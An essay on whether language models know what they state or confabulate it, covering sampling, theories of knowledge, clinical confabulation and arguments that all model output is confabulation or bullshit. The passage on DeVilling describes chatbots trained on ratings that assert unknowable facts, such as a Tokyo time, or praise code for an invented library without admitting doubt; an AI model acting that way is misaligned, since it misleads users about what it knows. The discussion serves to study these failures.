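# Do Language Models Know What They Say, or Confabulate It?

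## How a language model produces a statement, and what knowledge and confabulation are

A language model is a neural network trained to give a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They usually answer common factual questions correctly, but when asked about something obscure, they may invent an answer in equally confident prose. Engineers call these inventions hallucinations. Other writers call them confabulations, a term from neurology for the stories that some patients with damaged memories sincerely tell to fill the gaps.

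The choice of word also implies a view about the true answers. Suppose a chatbot states that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Perhaps it knows this, and its inventions are lapses in a process that mostly works. Or perhaps it invents every answer, and the inventions often match the facts because it learned from texts whose writers knew them. To judge between these views, it helps to understand how a chatbot produces an answer and to be fairly exact about "know" and "confabulate", two words that philosophers and clinicians have argued over for decades.

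### From a question to an answer

When someone types "What is the capital of Australia?", the system cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a transformer, the dominant design, processes these vectors. They start out generic and pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" takes in information from "class". In the question about Australia, the vector at the end of the text comes to carry information from both "capital" and "Australia". The network's internal states are all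 the numbers it computes between input and output.

From the final vector the network computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, T, is a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. A simple program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

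We can compare the question about Australia with another one, "When was Edda Varnholt born?" The name is made up and stands for any real person whose birthday the training text mentions once or not at all. The figures below are also invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra 97%, Sydney 2%, everything else 1% |
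| Edda Varnholt was | born 95%, everything else 5% |
| Edda Varnholt was born on | March 10%, May 9%, June 9%, October 9%, the other eight months just under 8% each |
| Edda Varnholt was born on March | 12 and 3 at 4% each, the other 29 days about 3% each |

The model puts most of its probability on one capital but spreads it almost evenly over dates. This spread affects only two tokens, "March" and "12". The probabilities for "was" and "born" are as concentrated as those for "Canberra", because English allows few alternatives there, and this makes the sentence fluent. Once the program has drawn "March", the network computes everything after it from text that includes that word. The reader sees "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Edda Varnholt was born on March 12" as the same kind of sentence, without the probabilities behind either.

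Repeating the questions reveals the difference. Three draws will all give Canberra about 91 times in 100. Three draws from dates spread evenly over the year will all match about once in 133,000 tries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried this on DeepSeek-V3, an open model, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told the model to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. At a temperature near zero the variation would disappear, since the program would pick the most probable token every time. The answer for Edda Varnholt's birthday would then look as consistent as Canberra, even though the model had no more information about it than before.

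Many current chatbots search the web or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This changes the text the model works from, but the model still produces each token in the way just described.

Training happens in two stages, which reward different things. In pretraining the network works through a huge body of text and pays a penalty at each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With Canberra at 97% the penalty is about 0.03. For a birthday spread evenly over 365 days it is about 5.9. A model that lacks the date can do no better than this. If it puts everything on one date it will usually pay far more, and if it puts its probability on "an unknown day" it will pay too, because in ordinary text a date nearly always follows the words "was born on". So the flat distribution is a good prediction by the standard of pretraining,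 and the false sentence arises when the program draws one date from it and prints that date as a statement. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors and would still fail at the task, which is to match the distribution of text. (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a paper of 2023, derives a statistical floor under errors of this kind.)

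Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chatbot by training it further on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, then on human rankings of its outputs and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. These later stages reward whatever the raters approve or the checker accepts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes reward models, which stand in for human judgment during this training, as imperfect proxies for truthfulness. Newer methods penalise invention directly. Grading can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a blind guess at a birthday has an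 expected score of 1/365, while the honest reply scores zero. Post-training can therefore push a model towards admitting ignorance about Edda Varnholt or towards confidently giving a date, depending on what its developers reward.

### What it takes to know something

Most philosophers who have tried to define knowledge start by requiring that a person believe something and that it be true. Because a guess can also be true, the traditional definition adds justification. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) stated the definition he meant to attack: S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. He found close variants in Roderick Chisholm, who required adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer, who required the right to be sure, and he thought Plato may have considered a similar definition.

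Gettier assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that anyone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing it. In his first story, Smith has applied for a job. The company's president has assured him that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. In the second story, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Both times Smith has a justified true belief, but we wouldn't call it knowledge, because his reasons have nothing to do with what makes the belief true.

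Much of the later work tries to identify the connection between belief and fact that Smith lacks. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, proposed that a person knows that p only if they can tell the actual situation apart from relevant situations in which p is false. In his example, Henry drives through the country and correctly identifies a barn, unaware that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He would have taken a fake for a barn just as readily, so most people hesitate to say that he knows. Goldman did not settle which alternatives count as relevant. Sydney is surely a relevant alternative when the question is the capital of Australia. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a model that gives every date the same probability cannot tell the right one from the rest.

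Three years later Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, applied a similar idea to justification. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and guesswork are not. The believer need not be able to give reasons or know that the belief is justified, so this theory, known as reliabilism, is comparatively easy to apply to machines.

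Reliabilism has a difficulty that Goldman himself raised and that is acute for language models: how reliable a process is depends on how broadly it is described. If the process is "drawing the next token from the model's probabilities", it produced both Canberra and March 12. If it is "answering questions about national capitals", it has an excellent record. Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be open to any content, which would rule out a category as narrow as capitals. But "answering where one token holds nearly all the probability" is also neutral about content, and it still separates the two answers. Researchers can measure how reliable that process is.

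Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his book of 1981, left justification out and added two conditionals to true belief:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets both conditionals tracks the truth. The conditional about falsity rules out cases like Gettier's, because Smith would still have believed his sentence about the Ford and Barcelona had Brown been elsewhere. To show why the conditional about truth is also needed, Nozick imagined a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. He would not believe this if he were not there. But the operators could as easily have given him the opposite belief, so his belief fails the conditional about truth. Nozick also required that the belief be formed by the same method in the situations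 being compared, so a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is, even if the family would have lied to her had he been ill.

For a language model, these conditionals are about other ways its training could have gone. If Australia's parliament had chosen another site for the capital, encyclopaedias and newspapers would have named that city, and a model trained on them would presumably name it too. But if Edda Varnholt had been born a day later, the model would most likely still have produced March 12.

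The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes two problems with Nozick's account. It allows that someone can know they have hands without knowing that they are not a handless brain in a vat, even though having hands rules that out. It also cannot explain knowledge of mathematics, because there is no situation in which a mathematical truth is false. Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson therefore proposed a different condition, safety, which says that S knows that p only if S could not easily have believed p falsely. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone glances at a clock at noon, and the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief about the time is true but not safe, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute earlier or later.

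Sosa's formula is "if S were to believe p, p would be true". This is the contrapositive of Nozick's conditional about falsity, but the two are not equivalent, because a conditional of this kind can be true when its contrapositive is false. For example, it may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away, since he may have wanted to go without her. Pritchard's version of the formula allows a few errors in situations that are only moderately close to the actual one, while Williamson's allows none in any close situation.

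Sampling lets us apply the idea of safety more literally than usual, because the same model answering the same question a second later is about as close a case as there could be. A model that happens to give Edda Varnholt's true birthday would get it wrong on almost every other draw, so the answer is unsafe. The answer "Canberra" is harder to judge, because it depends on what we count as the belief. If it is the printed sentence, a strict version of safety may count it as unsafe, since the model prints "Sydney" in two draws out of a hundred. If it is the internal state that favours Canberra, sampling doesn't make it unsafe, since that state is the same on every draw.

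Williamson (2000) went further, denying that knowledge can be analyzed as belief plus other conditions. On his view, knowing is itself a mental state. Like seeing or remembering that something is so, it is factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Safety describes the structure of knowledge but doesn't define it, because judging which cases are similar already depends on judging who knows what. If he is right, meeting a list of conditions would not prove that a language model knows anything, and the question of whether it does would include, from the start, whether it has mental states at all.

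A birthday that a model gets right by luck is not knowledge on any of these accounts. The accounts disagree about whether the model's answer about Canberra is knowledge, and those that require belief also depend on whether a language model believes anything, which is disputed.

### Confabulation in patients and in everyone else

The clinical term "confabulation" goes back to the psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who used it in the late nineteenth century to describe patients with amnesia. Korsakoff syndrome is a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after prolonged heavy drinking. Confabulation is a characteristic symptom, and doctors also see it after ruptured aneurysms, head injuries and encephalitis, and in some dementias.

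Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with memory problems from damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. He is not trying to deceive anyone. He cannot remember how long he has been married, so he gives a plausible figure and then makes up another claim to support it.

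Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which comes in reply to a question. Henry's answers are provoked, and in a sense so is everything a chatbot produces. Most confabulation in patients concerns their own past, and a language model has no past of that sort, but patients can also confabulate about general knowledge. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a woman, AB, who did both, although her doctors concluded that a cancer had made her stories more florid and persistent. The parallel is weaker in how patients and chatbots respond to correction. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction and act on what they have said, whereas chatbots often abandon an answer as soon as a user objects.

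People can also confabulate the reasons for their actions. Surgeons have treated some severe epilepsies by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people, speech depends on the left half. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of such a patient's brain and a snow scene to the right. The patient, known as P.S., then pointed to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The part of his brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow scene, so he invented his explanation of the shovel, although his explanation of the chicken was accurate.

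Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found something similar in healthy people. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns showed the same preference for the right. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that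 Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

From this Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices by applying a general theory about what makes people choose things, without looking inward at all. They claimed that this happens even when the explanation is correct. A person who rightly says that a loud noise made them irritable may have inferred it from the general belief that loud noises irritate people, as an outsider would.

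*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research is selective and that their new data may reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that steer people towards the answers they think it calls for. Nisbett and Wilson did choose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they reported that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' accounts. Bortolotti describes two other interpretations of the stockings experiment. The position of the rightmost pair may have made it look brighter, so that "I chose it because it was the brightest" gives the real cause of the choice and is wrong only about the stockings. Or people may have heard "why?" as a request for a good reason and supplied one. She still finds the original interpretation the most plausible. The strong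 conclusion about correct explanations is harder to establish than the existence of wrong ones, because a correct explanation doesn't show how the person arrived at it.

### Why some researchers apply the word to language models

Bernecker (2017) argues in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that confabulations can be true, although many clinical definitions require them to be false. A hypochondriac may seem to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and may really have had one that no doctor ever found. A patient who has lost all access to the facts of his life may give his correct age by chance. Bortolotti accordingly treats confabulation as an ill-grounded claim, one made without the relevant evidence. Bernecker disagrees with this too, since a confabulation can be well justified and a real memory poorly justified. He instead distinguishes confabulation by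 its history, in that the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the event. The required dependence resembles Nozick's tracking, with a past mental state in place of the fact.

Confabulation is filling a gap in memory or self-understanding with a plausible invention, without noticing the gap or intending to deceive. It differs from error, which is any false statement, whatever its cause. If every text a model learned from had the same misprinted date, the model would repeat the misprint, and that would be an error with a traceable source. Lying means believing one thing and saying another in order to mislead. Hallucination, in the ordinary sense, means seeing or hearing something that is not there.

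*Just noise in the neurons* (von Csefalvay, 2025) traces the engineering use of "hallucination" to a 2000 paper by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade on enlarging low-resolution pictures of faces, where the software had to supply pixels that the original lacked. The perceptual metaphor fits language models badly, and Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that he prefers "confabulation" as the correct term in psychology. The case for that word is that language models resemble Henry. When asked for a date that isn't in memory, both produce one of the right form anyway, without intending to deceive.

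Von Csefalvay rejects both words, arguing that each applies a disorder from human neurology to a system in which nothing has broken down. On this view, a model that outputs a false date is simply wrong, like a regression that misses a data point. The comparison with patients may also fail because Henry does not notice that he lacks the information, while a model's internal states may register that it has no date for Edda Varnholt. If they do, and training has led the model to produce a date anyway, the better human comparison is the one Kalai and colleagues use, a student bluffing in an exam.

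### Some outputs, or all of them

The sentence "language models confabulate" can mean that some of their outputs are confabulated, such as the answer "March 12". Few people dispute this, except those who object to the word "confabulate". The sentence can also mean that all of their outputs are confabulated, including the answer "Canberra". Writers often move from the first claim to the second by observing that the model is always doing the same thing, producing plausible text.

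If confabulations can be true, a model's many correct answers do not refute the claim that everything it says is confabulation. Even its correct answer that Australia's capital is Canberra may be a confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson similarly claimed that people's accurate explanations of their own behavior come from the same guesswork as their inaccurate ones, and are accurate because the guess was good. If a confabulation must be false by definition, a true answer cannot be one, and the claim that models always confabulate fails because of the definition, regardless of how language models work.

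Two answers produced by the same procedure can still differ in where their words come from, as they do when one witness remembers and another confabulates, though both testify one word at a time. The peak at Canberra exists because many people who knew the capital wrote it down, whereas nothing in the history of the flat distribution is connected to the day Edda Varnholt was born. On a causal definition like Bernecker's, that difference could be enough to put the two answers in separate classes. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. Models are trained that way, but this leaves open what the network came to compute in order to predict well.

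A defender of the claim that all of a model's outputs are confabulated can reply that their causal history goes back only to what people wrote. If people repeated a falsehood often enough, the model would give it just as high a probability and output it in the same way. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the model's true answers would have been different if the facts had been different. Examples of false birthdays show only that some outputs are confabulated, no matter how many researchers collect.

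## The case that everything a language model says is confabulation

An argument that everything a language model says is confabulation has to cover its right answers, such as "Canberra", as well as its wrong ones, such as "March 12". Writers have tried to base such an argument on the single process that produces all of a model's output, its lack of contact with anything but text, its indifference to truth, and the gap between what it can recite and what it does. Some of them would not use the word "confabulation", but most agree that a model's true statements are no better grounded than its false ones.

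### One process for true and false answers

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each node is a token, and each edge carries the probability of moving to another token, given the text so far. Temperature and similar settings change how much the walk varies, but they add no constraint related to truth or evidence. They argue that the program draws true and false sentences from the same distribution, with "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", so a sentence is true when the probabilities happen to coincide with the facts.

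A model's true answers aren't lucky just because the same process produces false ones. Human vision also produces truths and falsehoods by one process. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. The same visual system lets a carpenter see which of two planks is longer, and we don't call the carpenter's correct judgment luck. Memory and mental arithmetic also sometimes go wrong while working in their usual way. If a process's errors made its successes lucky, nobody would know anything they could have been wrong about.

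People can trust their vision because what they see depends on what is there. If the planks had been swapped, the carpenter would have picked the other one. A defender of the argument can therefore repair it by adding that the process that produces a language model's statements, unlike vision, does not distinguish true statements from false ones. The model would then be in the same position as Goldman's Henry, who cannot tell a real barn from the fake ones around it.

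In terms of probability, the claim that the process does not discriminate between true and false answers means that p(s | true) = p(s | false) for every internal state s that a model may be in as it answers. By Bayes' theorem, p(true | s) = p(true). Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. If the claim is true, every answer has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the internal state behind it. Now suppose instead that one state accompanies three quarters of the answers, and that 95% of those are right, compared with 35% of the rest. The model still scores 80%, but anyone who could read its internal states would know which answers to doubt. Only experiments can show which description fits a real model.

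The simplest form of the claim has a problem, because a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 97% and "March" 10% is in different states when it produces the two answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that probability concentrates on whatever the training texts repeat, and that "concentration is not understanding". *Language Without Propositions* (2026) gives the example of Pluto, which older texts call the ninth planet far more often than a dwarf planet. A model that had learned only what people commonly write might give "ninth planet" as high a probability as "Canberra". A fair test would therefore compare true statements with false ones that are equally common in the training text, and the revised argument depends on how models do in such tests.

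*Language Without Propositions* also offers a reason to expect them to fail. Only propositions, the claims that whole sentences make, can be true or false, but models represent tokens. The paper develops a 2025 remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the claim that Paris is the capital of France. The training texts also aren't labeled to show which of their claims are true. The two problems are independent, since a model trained only on true claims might still have no way of representing them as true.

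But a network that takes in tokens can represent more than tokens. After a few layers, the vector for one token carries information from many others, which is why Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, consider the picture of a walk on a graph too crude. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that the middle layers contain propositional content. *Language Without Propositions* rejects this suggestion partly for playing down how often models hallucinate, but a system can represent propositions and still make frequent errors, as people do.

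### What an octopus could learn from a cable

A system trained only on text may lack access to meaning, which is more basic than a way to mark truth. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from form alone. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They write meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, but a model's training data contains only expressions.

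Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate desert islands. They exchange messages using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends, and it has noticed which words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

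O handles small talk well. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for B's opinion. O cannot build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to praise A's inventions, so O does the same, and A may be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no useful reply because it never connected the words "bear" and "sticks" to actual bears and sticks. Bender and Koller add that O's earlier messages made sense only because A read a meaning into them.

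Current chatbots give sensible advice about the bear because their training texts include many descriptions of bears and of what people have done with sticks. The story therefore fails as a forecast of what a system can say after learning from enough text, though it may still be right about meaning. Bender and Koller can answthat a larger archive only delays the request that reveals the octopus's lack of understanding, although the length of the delay depends on how much of the world's structure a network can recover from symbols alone.

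In *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), the data scientist Alvarado traces the problem to the theory of language that engineers built into the models. This theory is the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s and which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. To apply it, a program slides a window along a text and pairs each word with its neighbours. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", a window of two words on each side pairs "fox" with "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over". The program then uses the pairs from a whole corpus to compute a vector for each word. In one set of these vectors, the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "lady" and "king". Arithmetic on the vectors also solves analogies. For example, "male" minus "king" plus "queen" gives a vector close to "female".

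The procedure a language model uses to write about a queen never involves a queen. Alvarado concludes that models' falsehoods follow from their design, and that even their true sentences are true by accident. Alvarado calls these true sentences "unjustified true belief" because the models have none of the means people use to seek or check the truth. This sets a high standard for justification. Goldman's reliabilism requires only that the process tend to produce true beliefs, and learning from texts whose writers had seen queens might do that.

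Externalists about reference hold that speakers can talk about a thing without having had any contact with it. On the theory in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies to AI, the name "Paris" refers to Paris because of the history of its use. People pass the name on to one another, and later speakers can use it to talk about Paris even if they can't describe the city correctly. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who picks up the name "Peano" from a single sentence and can then use it to refer to the mathematician. A model's words have the same kind of history, because its training texts contain words that people used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen say that this answers a narrower question than Bender and Koller's, which was whether a system can learn the relation between words and what they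 mean.

In Kripke's chain, however, whoever picks up a name must intend it to stand for whatever it stood for when the previous speaker used it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a system without intentions therefore cannot borrow a reference by deferring to others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) leaves open whether models could have such intentions, and adds that an inherited causal link may not be enough unless learning has also given the model's states the function of dealing with the world. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue instead that existing theories of human language already make chatbots' output meaningful, and point out that even people's words can differ from what the speaker had in mind.

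Anyone who argues that models confabulate everything would weaken their own case by winning this dispute, because a confabulation is a claim about something. When Henry said that his children were adopted, his statement could be false only because his words referred to his children. If the words in a model's output referred to nothing, "Canberra is the capital" would be neither true nor false, and neither would the invented birthday. The charge of confabulation therefore needs something like the externalists' conclusion that a model's words can refer. That conclusion isn't evidence that models know what they say, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

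### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept to ChatGPT. Routledge (2025) reviews their paper's critics and joins them in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*

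Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Their main argument is that all of ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce humanlike text, accurate or not. Its accuracy does not change this conclusion, since a bullshitter can be right more often than chance and good bullshit usually contains some truth. More tentatively, they suggest that ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, because it passes itself off as a speaker with beliefs.

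The argument that ChatGPT bullshits even if it has no intentions is weaker than it looks. A rock has no intentions either, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT differs because it produces text that looks like sincere statements. But this describes only how the text looks, and *Language Without Propositions* argues that the comparison with people is misleading here. On its account, human bullshitters understand the norm of truth and could speak truthfully if they wished, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

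Routledge objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept doesn't work without one. Actors rehearsing a script are indifferent to the truth of their lines, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting. In a shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge compares a language model to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north because the two roughly coincide. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well probability tracks truth depends on the training texts and on later training. On this analogy, a model that only predicts words can still have a connection with truth, but the connection can fail where common text and fact diverge, as a compass fails near a magnet.

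In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the philosopher who blogs as hilariusbookbinder argues that a chatbot's output is too orderly to be bullshit. Someone who wandered through a library reading out sentences at random would be bullshitting, but a chatbot's mistakes connect real pieces of information and fill the gaps between them. The essay compares these mistakes to the inventions of William Thompson, an amnesic patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Within minutes Thompson mistook Sacks for a customer at his delicatessen, an old friend, a kosher butcher and a car mechanic, and each time the world made sense to him. The essay supports using the word "confabulation", but only for errors, and it accepts that models possess facts about the world.

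Hicks, Humphries and Slater say little about post-training, which is now central to much of the dispute. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human ratings makes the problem worse. Raters prefer full, polished answers to admissions of ignorance, so the training rewards models for seeming reliable. In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and did not admit that it could not know the time until the user challenged it. In another, a chatbot wrote code for an imaginary software library and praised its speed.

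However, DeVilling attributes the indifference to the reward, which developers can change. DeVilling proposes rewarding models for expressing justified confidence and for declining to answer when they lack evidence. Developers already train models on mathematical problems where they reward only correct answers, and anyone who calls the resulting answers indifferent to truth has to ignore how the model came to give them. The remedy is harder to apply to a question about Edda Varnholt's birthday, because a grader would need to know the date, or know that the model doesn't. Even a model that gives better answers may not tell users how unsure it is. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is accurate, but it misleads users because it states all 50 answers without expressing any doubt.

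Some training methods produce indifference to truth and others reduce it, so it is a poor basis for a claim about every possible output. It is also an odd basis for the word "confabulation", since Henry was trying to give the right answer. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves reject the word for ChatGPT.

### Reciting the rules and breaking them

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' knowledge does not guide what they do. Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the sense that books contain it, and that their statements would have been different had the facts been different. But in older knowledge-based AI systems, a mechanism chose actions by consulting stored facts, so different facts would have led to different actions. According to Broersen, chatbots have no such mechanism.

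Chess is the main example. When asked for the rules, a chatbot lists them all, including obscure ones that many amateurs have never heard of. In a game it plays fairly well, but then it makes an illegal move. Broersen argues that the chatbot recites the rules by continuing patterns from chess books and chooses moves by continuing patterns from recorded games, and that nothing connects the two. In a small experiment, Broersen got a chatbot to confirm that it should comply with users' special requests and then asked it to stop responding, but it responded anyway. Chatbots also apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. Broersen thinks hallucinations have the same cause: what a sentence claims doesn't constrain the sentences that follow, so a text that has departed from the facts gets further from them.

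Broersen uses a thought experiment to argue that more training cannot help. In it, a model is trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but report games played by the correct rules. Human readers would notice the conflict, but the model would recite the wrong rules and play by the correct ones, because predicting tokens requires nothing more. Broersen infers that existing models look consistent only because the people who wrote their training texts were consistent. The writers' knowledge caused both what they said about chess and how they played it, and the model learned the correlation but not its cause.

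The thought experiment shows that token prediction doesn't guarantee a connection between reciting a rule and playing by it. It leaves open whether networks trained on ordinary, consistent texts form one anyway. They might, since using a single representation of the rule for both could be an efficient way to predict such texts. People can also state a rule without following it. Many English speakers say you should never end a sentence with a preposition, but regularly do so themselves. Broersen replies to such comparisons that people who are shown a contradiction give reasons and then change either their behaviour or their opinion, while a chatbot apologises because developers trained it to.

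A concession in one of Broersen's footnotes weakens the case more. Developers steer chatbots with written instructions, and Broersen admits that the resulting behaviour does rest on stated knowledge, though the instructions may conflict with what the model learned in training. If a chatbot writes in its intermediate reasoning that a pinned bishop cannot move, the network computes its next tokens from text that includes that sentence. So the claim that a chatbot never acts on what it states is too strong. How often it does so is an empirical question. An experimenter could alter what a network has learned about a rule and see whether its moves change along with its statement of the rule.

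### The feeling of knowing

Quattrociocchi and colleagues examine how such systems affect their readers. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a scene to weighing values, and match each with a supposed counterpart in a language model. They find a "fault line" at every stage. For instance, a model splits a string of text into pieces instead of perceiving a situation. It also has to produce an output even when a person could withhold judgment. They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns several documents for readers to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer. People are susceptible because they treat fluency and confidence as signs of truth. In a mock trial, for example, jurors rated confident witnesses as more credible.

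Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. It is therefore a serious worry about readers, but weak evidence on whether models know what they say. Someone who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis without asking for reasons has the same feeling of knowing, even though the doctor does know. The conclusion about models depends entirely on the further claim that they have no internal means of forming, testing or revising beliefs.

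Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it, which sets a person with a body, a history, instruments, colleagues and institutions against a model without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People on their own also mistake correlation for cause, misjudge their confidence and fail to suspend judgment, and science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers expose their errors. Cabitza and Colombo attribute understanding to the whole practice of using the model rather than to the model itself, so their reply makes unaided people look less reliable without making the model look much better.

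### What the position predicts

Everyone in this debate expects models to state some falsehoods fluently and readers to believe some of them, so more examples of either won't settle the debate. The claim that models confabulate everything has other implications that evidence could more easily disprove.

The boldest claim concerns uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models lack internal monitors for uncertainty, and that a chatbot's "I'm not sure" doesn't reflect any internal confidence signal. If they are right, a probe (a small classifier trained to read information off a network's internal states) should do no better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A chatbot should also express doubt about Australia's capital as often as about an obscure person's birthday, except on topics where it has learned that people hedge. Anyone who thinks models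 know some things and guess at others would expect the opposite.

Proponents also predict that making models larger will not help, because larger models estimate probabilities better but still have nothing that evaluates truth. Rising accuracy scores are not a test of this prediction, since all sides expect a model that better estimates human text to produce more true statements. A better test is whether larger models get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

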